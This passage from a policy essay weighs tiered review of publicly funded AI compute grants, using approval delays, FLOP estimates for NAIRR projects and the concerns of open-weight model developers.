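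Approval takes time even when nobody objects. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including the NAIRR pilot. In eight or nine of them, the public terms did not clearly allow winners to begin the intended work without further action by their university. Lavinda won 25 places on a commercial AI service and asked her university whether supervised students could use them. After 18 days she had received only an automatic ticket. One case doesn't show how common such delays are, but a new review would add to whatever universities already require. Setting conditions would also be a change for American funders. Lavinda cites a study of more than 40,000 federal grant notices, which found that agencies promoted AI but rarely set conditions on how recipients used it.

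Advocates can reply that most academics would never face a serious review. The main NAIRR contributions counted earlier come to about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the programme divided all of that into grants just large enough for full review in the example above, it could make only 77 grants, whereas it has supported about 900 projects. The total would have to be nearly six times as large before half the projects could reach the upper threshold. Shared equally among all 900, the actual total would give each project about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is inside the lightest tier.

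Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend exempting small-scale computing from compute-based controls. They expect the overwhelming majority of academics and nonprofits to use subsidised compute for socially useful work, but warn that it must still be overseen, because poorly supervised grants in other fields have paid for unjustifiably risky or unethical research. Tiered access fits both points fairly well, since it concentrates scrutiny on a few projects and leaves the rest alone.

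Refusing someone a grant of public compute restricts them much less than refusing them a licence, because they can still do the work on other machines if they can afford to. Clear rules about a project's size and subject would also help, because they leave less to a panel's opinion of who deserves to do research.

This reply works better for professors than for open-source developers. The few projects above the upper threshold would include the large open-weight models that those developers most want to train, and the review might end with a request not to publish the weights. An advocate could raise the threshold to please them, but would then give up review of the models that are hardest to recall after release.
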